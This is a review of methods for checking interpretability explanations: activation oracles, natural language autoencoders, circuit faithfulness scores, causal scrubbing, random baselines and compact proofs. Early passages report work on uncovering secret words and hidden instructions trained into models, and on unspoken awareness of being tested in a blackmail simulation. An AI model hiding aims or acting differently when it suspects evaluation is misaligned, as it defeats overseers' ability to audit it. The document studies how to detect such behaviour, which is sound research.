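They trained oracles for four models, which took only 10 chip-hours for Qwen3-8B. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also did better at uncovering hidden instructions (59% compared with 52%). Oracles were the best method on three of four such tasks, even compared with methods that only involve talking to the model.

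The secret word wasn't in the prompts, so the oracle couldn't have found it just by recovering nearby text. Many other apparent successes may be explained by that kind of recovery. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often paraphrase words near the activation, which is what most of their training examples teach them to do. Because they are capable language models, they can also sometimes answer from their own knowledge. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when researchers pushed for detail, they confidently made things up. *Building better activation oracles* describes newer versions that are easier to use but only marginally more capable.

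Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that rewording a question could move the scores by about 10%. They also point out that an oracle can use the question to guess the answer. If researchers ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may say "yes" only because that is plausible. An NLA mentioning Russian without such a prompt is stronger evidence.

NLAs can also describe the difference between two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took versions of a model that each had a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and gave the difference to a verbaliser. Its output revealed the word for most versions. Training the NLA further on such differences improved the results on versions it had not seen.

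### Giving the describer more to read

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to give NLAs more information and make their descriptions more truthful. Their verbaliser for Qwen3-8B reads the activations from 28 layers at the chosen token, along with a learned summary of activations at earlier tokens. Training began with descriptions that Claude wrote for five positions in each of 100,000 web documents, followed by 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

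They then added 50 rounds in which Claude rewarded specific, correct claims and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they had tried this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

One set of tests asked for a blogger's age (901 posts), an old book's period (996 extracts) and an essay writer's first language (849 essays by learners and native speakers of English). A model might pick up these facts from a text without being able to report them. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately when it read descriptions from a basic NLA than when it read the text. The activations therefore seem to contain knowledge that the model doesn't normally state. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so someone with access to it would have had little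 need for the descriptions in these tests.

Another test came closer to measuring whether NLA descriptions can explain why a model did something. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the mark. The improved NLA did no better on this test than the basic one, and training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which NLAs didn't help people or models predict the effect of changing a prompt any better than they could from the transcript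 alone.

Reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 rounds of training, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had just solved. The verbaliser has limited space, so it may leave out details that matter to an auditor in favour of details that matter more for reconstruction.

### Testing the claim or trusting the tool

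A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can draw its own conclusions, whereas a linear probe is too simple to add much that isn't in the activation. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, so researchers who use an NLA to understand one opaque network rely on two more. This may be acceptable for laboratories that now put specific safety problems ahead of understanding whole networks. But some researchers argue that people should trust a tool less the more complex it is, at least when nobody can check its answers.

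One reply is that we should judge a specific claim by whether someone can test it, however simple or complex the tool that produced it. Simple tools can mislead too. In one case, someone read the weights of a small transformer and concluded that it had learned to match brackets, but a few test sentences showed that it attended to the most recent bracket without keeping track of nesting. The NLA for Opus 4.6, by contrast, was opaque and often wrong about details, but its output suggested a fault in the training data that the researchers looked for and found.

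The reply works well for claims like these. It helps less with the questions safety researchers most want an NLA to answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues, because there is no independent record of a model's hidden beliefs and aims to check against. Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a test model, but they can't do that for a model whose real aims they want to discover.

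In a simulation that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, one description suggested that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had not said so: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the activations towards awareness of testing, and usually less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

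These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the difference is a belief, because an activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would probably produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of testing, but they advise using the percentages only to compare situations. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test a fifth of the time.

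They recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes and treating them as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Among the claims they could check against the text, recurring ones were more likely to be true. But the same verbaliser writes every description and could repeat a mistake, so recurrence isn't independent confirmation.

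## Testing a circuit by replacing the rest of the network

A claim about a circuit is easier to check than a description written by another model, because researchers can intervene on the network. If a few attention heads and neurons produce a behaviour, that behaviour should continue when the rest of the network stops contributing to it.

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of the rest of the network, which is called ablation. They can't delete the rest because later layers need some input from it. Each component's activation can be replaced with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on one other input (resampling). In indirect object identification, where a model has to work out which of two people receives something, the other input might be the same sentence with three unrelated names.

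### Scoring a circuit

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit. Circuit studies often measure the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They then compare three versions of the network:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full network − everything ablated)

Suppose the full network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.2 and the circuit 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0.2) = 3.2 / 3.8 = 0.84, so it recovers 84% of the score lost to full ablation.

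To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit, keep everything else and apply the same formula. Under Arora and colleagues' definition, a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. If ablating the circuit in the example lowered the score only to 2.1, completeness would be 1.9 / 3.8 = 0.5. The circuit would be fairly faithful, but the researchers would have missed other components that can do much of the same work.

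The whole network scores perfectly on both measures, so a circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. Early studies checked this by hand. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, instead measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and favour methods that do well at small sizes.

### What each kind of replacement removes

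*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. For example, some replaced whole components while others replaced single connections, and some replaced activations only at certain tokens.

These choices greatly changed the results. The best-known circuit for indirect object identification, in GPT-2, originally scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the procedure, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. It also depended on whether they averaged over prompts before or after computing percentages. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, the circuit recovers 3.3 / 4.1 of the total, or 80%, but the average of its two percentages, 75% and 300%, is 188%. The circuit also matched the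 model much better on average than on many individual prompts.

Some of this variation arises because different replacements test different claims. An average or a resampled value preserves what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Zeros remove this shared information too, so a circuit tested with zeros must include the parts that cause the network to produce a name at all.

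Miller and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a simple program instead of learned through training. The transformer calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if the replacements are zeros but not if they are resampled. An earlier comparison graded three search methods, which used resampling, against the circuit for zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for resampling and adjusted two of them to test connections instead of whole components.

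### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which parts of a network matter but not what they do. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter test of both. Researchers must state what each important part computes, and the test then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever their account implies that this won't hurt performance.

Suppose a network takes three numbers, and researchers claim that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends only on whether either check succeeds. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. It can't take B's activation from that input, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. Any part that supposedly doesn't matter can get its activation from a random input. The test makes all these swaps at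 once, working back from the output, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the claim is right, performance should stay the same.

Few accounts have done well on this test. When Redwood Research tested a detailed description of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the description recovered 72% of the model's performance. The usual explanation of induction heads, the pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, recovered only 35% in a two-layer model, so it left out much of what the heads were doing. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers let the second head compare three consecutive tokens and added some other routes for information.

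Passing the test doesn't prove that an account is right. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. An account can also score too high by leaving out components that suppress a rule of thumb, since suppressing the rule lowers performance on inputs where it works.

Co-author Buck Shlegeris later commented that this was still the most reasonable measure by a wide margin. He thought few people had adopted it partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he believed the explanations really were bad. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method had been useful on toy models, where an account of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

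OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have unusually simple circuits, but Gao and colleagues say that even these are not completely faithful to the network. If a neuron only signals whether a variable contains a string, all its "yes" values should be interchangeable. The researchers tested this by forcing each part of a circuit to take just two values, which worked for some tasks but not for others. Some parts carry information in the size of their values. One part of the bracket-counting circuit, for instance, has different levels outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The circuits also performed much worse when the rest of the network took random real values instead of averages.

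Gao and colleagues still defend replacing activations with their averages. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on parts outside it, and that the values should then usually make the circuit look worse. They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts can hide part of a circuit. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name. Circuits tested with these swaps easily got good scores but seemed unsatisfactory when the researchers examined them. Even so, the researchers think some version of causal scrubbing will be necessary for full confidence.

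### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If unnatural values made every circuit look worse by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether they can. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour.

Each circuit gets a faithfulness score on 100 prompts, based on how closely its output probabilities match the full model's. A separate measure, Q, uses 100 new prompts. It is usually the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including answers the model gets wrong. The score misranks a pair of circuits if one has the better score and the other has the higher Q.

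The researchers first made pairs of circuits by editing published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in a circuit with others from elsewhere in the network. In one task, Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and should choose a later year. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked.

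| Task | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the Greater-Than score did no better than choosing at random, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had a much lower Q, by about 25 percentage points on average.

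The score misranked pairs more often when automatic search methods had found the circuits for the same four tasks. With resampled values, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Other common scores, including one based on logit differences, did about as badly.

The problem is less serious for resampling than these percentages suggest. The average loss in Q among the misranked pairs was 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so one point is about three answers out of 300. They set no minimum gap for counting a misranking, and some of the smallest gaps could be due to chance. But among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings with resampled values involved a loss of at least five points.

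### Conditions the circuit never meets

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes the problem to what it calls context distortion. The circuit's parts still compute during the test, but some of their inputs differ from those they would receive in the full network.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes ReLU(a − b), where a comes from inside the circuit and b from outside. On one prompt, a is 3 and b is 2, so the neuron outputs 1. Replacing b with zero changes the output to 3, and replacing it with 5, its value on another prompt, changes the output to 0. The network produces both a = 3 and b = 5, but it may never produce them on the same prompt. A circuit whose output changes little under such combinations can score better than one that describes the network more accurately.

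To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored a random selection of the original signals from outside the circuits and checked whether the score now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. They tried up to 50 selections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection also worked on new prompts. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

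This is good evidence that a few outside signals can decide which circuit looks more faithful. It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes, because 50 attempts give many chances to change a close ranking. It would help to know how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking. Restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so the researchers don't propose restoration as a new scoring method.

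### A yardstick with the same weakness

Q has a similar problem. The researchers resample the values outside the circuit, so Q measures how often the circuit gives the model's answers under this artificial condition, not how its components behave in the intact network. A circuit that contains the right mechanism but depends on outside signals could have a low Q. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agrees with its model only 34% of the time.

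Zeros and averages misrank more pairs than resampling does, but this result is harder to interpret because Q, the standard of comparison, is itself a resampling test, which gives resampling an advantage. The comparison might have come out differently if Q had used zeros.

The results for resampling don't have this bias. In resampling, the score and Q both test the circuit under the same kind of distorted conditions, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. They also use different prompts and different measures. The score compares all the output probabilities, while Q usually depends only on the final answer. A small change in probabilities can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a larger change elsewhere can leave it the same. So in some of these pairs, it isn't clear which circuit is worse.

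The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown failures to choose the right mechanism, only failures to choose the circuit with the better behaviour. They do give some evidence for Q, which usually falls as they replace more of a published circuit and is at least 97% for ten circuits whose mechanisms are known.

### Networks with a known answer

Those ten circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to carry out known algorithms, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the true mechanism. These transformers also show the limits of Q, because the circuits that best match a model's answers can differ from the known mechanism. On one InterpBench task, the known mechanism agreed with the full model 97.8% of the time, while 30 different circuits of the same size from one search method averaged 100%.

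Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for indirect object identification as part of MIB, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They measured how likely each method was to rank a true connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The most direct method, which replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect, scored only 0.28. It had been among the best at finding faithful circuits for the same task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly here because it was so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several are replaced together.

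Circuits may also be easier to rank correctly in networks built for testing than in real ones. With resampled values, the score misranked 8.7% of pairs of discovered circuits in InterpBench and 18.0% in the pretrained models.

### Current results on MIB

Most of MIB uses ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways:

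- **CPR** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly.
- **CMD** is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and it rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, it will give that answer a higher logit than the full model does. A faithfulness of 1.3 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD. CMD is the better guide for someone who wants to know how the model works.

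Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. The best methods reach 0.01 or less for indirect object identification and arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.18 for the harder science questions. These methods use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, which is much faster than making the replacements. By this measure, finding circuits for simple tasks is close to solved, although the misranking results show that a good score doesn't guarantee the right circuit.

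*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. A combination of four existing methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 for indirect object identification in GPT-2. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits preferred the right answer far more strongly than GPT-2 does. The same method had a CMD of 0.03, which must come from a different set of circuits, since no single set could average 2.43 and stay so close to 1.

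Newer methods have the same problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its method with a recent one, Matryoshka Attribution. On the paper's tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had the best CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD, so anyone who looked only at CPR would have chosen the method whose circuits least resembled the model. Most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR on MIB also came from faithfulness above 1.

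Averages over a benchmark can also hide whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Llama, for example, missed 122 of the 586 questions in MIB's harder science test. A circuit that answered all 122 correctly would be more accurate than Llama on those questions, but it would describe Llama less faithfully than a circuit that made the same mistakes.

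MIB also uses interchange interventions from causal abstraction to test methods for finding a proposed algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Rotations learned by distributed alignment search did best overall, while SAE features did no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. Even the rotations gave only weak evidence of a variable for carrying the one in addition, with at most 65% accuracy in Llama's best layer.

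In the competition, one team improved on these results with nonlinear maps. Arad and colleagues consider this significant progress, though flexible maps can also match algorithms that a network doesn't use. MIB's private test for indirect object identification contains names that a map hasn't seen in training, which gives some protection against maps that only memorise.

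## Checking explanations against baselines, repeated analyses and proofs

Flexible alignment maps got perfect scores on untrained networks, so a high score alone doesn't show that a method has found something a network learned. Researchers can check for this problem by running the same method on a random network. They can also repeat an analysis with other reasonable settings to see whether the explanation changes, or try to use the explanation to prove something about the network's behaviour.

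### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem, because many of the field's false findings would survive the usual correction.

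The paper proposes comparing a trained network with copies that have the same architecture but random weights. Researchers apply the same method to all of them and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 50 of them match it, p is about 0.5, so the score is typical of a random network.

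The paper tries this on linear probes, with 100 random networks for each task. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on random networks.

A third task used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the initial vectors for each token. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly near the end of the network.

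Unlike a dead salmon, a random network contains information about its input. The words of a film review reveal a lot about whether it is positive, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. A probe can correctly find it there, but that doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment, because the probe could have got it from the words. The relevant evidence for that claim is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

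The kind of random network also matters. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers added anything.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each model. One version had the model's weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

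They also included a control with no consistent structure to find, in which they used the trained model but replaced a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each feature. In many settings, it did about as well with features from random networks as with features from trained ones. The control scored close to chance, so the test could at least detect a complete lack of structure. Features from random networks scored relatively badly in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

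Most features from the random networks were active on only one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. A feature that responds only to "trainers" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network needn't have learned anything to produce it. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, but Heap and colleagues found it by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature.

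They also offer a defence of the SAEs. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few feature directions, so that x = Dz, where D contains the directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes the features' directions from D to WD but not their strengths, so an SAE might find the same features after the layer as before it. This argument isn't exact for layers with a nonlinear function, but in small experiments random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes to increase it. The SAEs may therefore describe random networks quite faithfully, capturing structure that came from the text.

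### Sparse autoencoders that are partly random

Researchers can also randomise the SAE and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they fixed the SAE's directions at random and trained only the rest. This SAE accounted for 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for a normal SAE. But the single best feature for detecting a concept, such as a programming language or the topic of a news story, was right about 70% of the time in both kinds of SAE. Each SAE had 73,728 features, so some were bound to match a concept by chance.

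Another version let the directions move during training but kept them near their random starting points. Its results were much closer to the normal SAE's. It accounted for 79% of the variation, and its features scored 0.88 on how well descriptions predicted them, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE.

This second result is less damaging than it looks, because the constraint on the directions left a lot of room for learning. They only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given real feature, but turning 37 degrees toward that feature would raise the cosine between them to about 0.6. The fully random directions are a stricter test, and normal SAEs clearly beat them at reconstruction and at editing single facts.

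A further experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Beating a random baseline would not have shown how many features the SAEs had missed.

### Why several circuits can fit one network

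An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how identifiability can fail. A network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1.

Setting just one of A and B to zero never changes the output, so each is a perfect circuit on its own, as is the pair. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair, even though only the pair describes the network accurately, and gives no reason to choose between A and B.

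A different experiment distinguishes the candidate circuits. If researchers set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit containing both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish the candidates.

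The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively had 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations, which makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations. When they increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations they found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different even if they describe the same algorithm in different places. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network to compute up to four functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Large language models do far more than four things, so they might have fewer rival explanations for their size. But the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that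 distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates.

### One task analysed thousands of times

Someone who relies on a circuit needs to know whether another competent analyst would have found a similar one. This could become a legal question, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether circuits would be stable enough to use in that documentation.

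Mahale looked for circuits that perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make. These included the search method, the replacement values, the score, the rule for setting the circuit's size and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published work. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings.

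A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it was mostly in and how many components it involved. Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because the rest yielded no circuit that met the threshold. Two of these claims, picked at random, differed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour came from many components, mostly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it came from a few components, mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

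No single choice explained the disagreement. Using the same score every time had the largest effect of the seven choices, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Circuit size, which results from the other choices, mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, 27.1% of pairs differed.

Circuits also led to more consistent claims than chance, on average. When circuits of equal size were compared and the claim still mentioned size, 27.5% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Both figures average very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 connections or more all led to the same claim, while 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs of smaller circuits differed. Random circuits were more consistent from 500 to 2,000 connections, but only because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so nearly always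 leads to the same claim.

A bigger reservation is that a third of the circuits had just 10 connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer on only about 51% of examples. Disagreement between circuits that hardly do the task isn't good evidence of how much good circuits would disagree, though the study does show that published settings can produce very poor circuits. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a smaller version on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

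### Different circuits with the same function

Even good circuits can have different connections and still describe the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found this when they compared circuits for copying rare and common tokens. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. They then swapped internal activations between rare and common tokens and found them interchangeable. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement suggested the same conclusion.

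Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected a difference in both the connections and the function of the circuits. In the original copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

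Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits might also be interchangeable by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, while unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits don't do the same thing.

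This conclusion is sound for the collection as a whole, but it gives little evidence about whether GPT-2 has more than one mechanism for the task. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, so little agreement between them could be expected. The largest were right on about 95% of examples and agreed on about 92%. Their kappa was low because they made their few mistakes on different examples.

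Another difference is that Makou and colleagues changed the data but kept one search method, while Mahale changed the method. Both results are consistent with the possibility that a fixed method tends to find interchangeable circuits, while changing the method often produces circuits that do something else.

Makou and colleagues suggest repeating a circuit search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. They also warn against a common shortcut in testing, keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. The shortcut raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

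### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas baselines and repeated analyses rely on samples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network is accurate. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed minimum accuracy close to the real one.

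Both parts of the score are necessary. Proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no effort. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes far too long for most networks.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check every one. Their explanation was that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

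| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The third goes further by treating many inputs together, which is possible because attention depends mainly on the size of each number.

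The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. Attention, for example, follows one main pattern that is about 620 times stronger than the next, but weaker patterns remain. Some of the shortest proofs assume that only the main pattern matters and count the rest as error. These proofs tended to give tighter bounds when the main pattern was more dominant in the network. This is some evidence that the bound measures faithfulness, since the proofs were the same length and only the accuracy of the explanation varied.

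### Why unexplained noise weakens a proof

A proof, unlike an ablation test, has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the worst values they could. Suppose the input is 30, 29, 29, 29. According to the explanation, 30 gets 3.4 units of attention and each 29 gets one, so 30 receives about 53% of the total, slightly more than the three 29s combined. If an unexplained part could favour 29 by more than this margin, the proof can't count the input as one the network gets right, even if the network always does.

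The allowance for error grows when a proof treats parts separately. Suppose one part adds y to the right answer's lead and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Together they have no effect. But a proof that uses the worst case for each part would set y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and so allow for the lead falling by 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table would have been 34.9%.

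That remedy depends on knowing how the parts are related, but often the leftover errors have no pattern that anyone can identify. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in size. A proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for 100. If the next step multiplies this by another allowance that is 100 times too large, the total allowance is 10,000 times too large.

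Gross and colleagues had this problem when they tried to shorten the proof further. Attention in their network depends on a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of that product was very accurate. But calculating the product takes time, so they tried approximating each matrix separately. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect the same difficulty in deeper networks, where errors pass through many layers.

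A weak bound therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. The explanation might be right about everything the network learned, while the errors cancel for no reason that anyone could state briefly. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would make the bounds tighter but no longer certain.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was produced, and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025. Compact proofs require a precise definition of a correct output. That is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a definition for an honest answer or a safe plan.

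## When a simplified explanation is good enough

Critics who say that simple methods distort complex networks must also show that the distortion matters for the description's intended use. Scientists in other fields often learn a lot from descriptions they know to be false.

### A false equation that explains gases

The ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules), it is:

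pressure = R × temperature / volume

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by assuming that molecules have no size and don't attract one another, which is false for every real gas. Yet the law explains why halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure: the molecules are packed twice as densely, so twice as many hit each patch of wall every second. Including their size and attraction would make the explanation longer and, under ordinary conditions, hardly change the answer.

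The van der Waals equation includes both in a simple form:

pressure = R × temperature / (volume − b) − a / volume²

The number b represents the space the molecules take up, and a represents how strongly they attract one another. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the two equations differ by about 0.4%. When the same gas is compressed to half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar (1 bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere) and the van der Waals equation gives about 40. At higher pressures, the gas becomes a liquid, which the ideal gas law never predicts.

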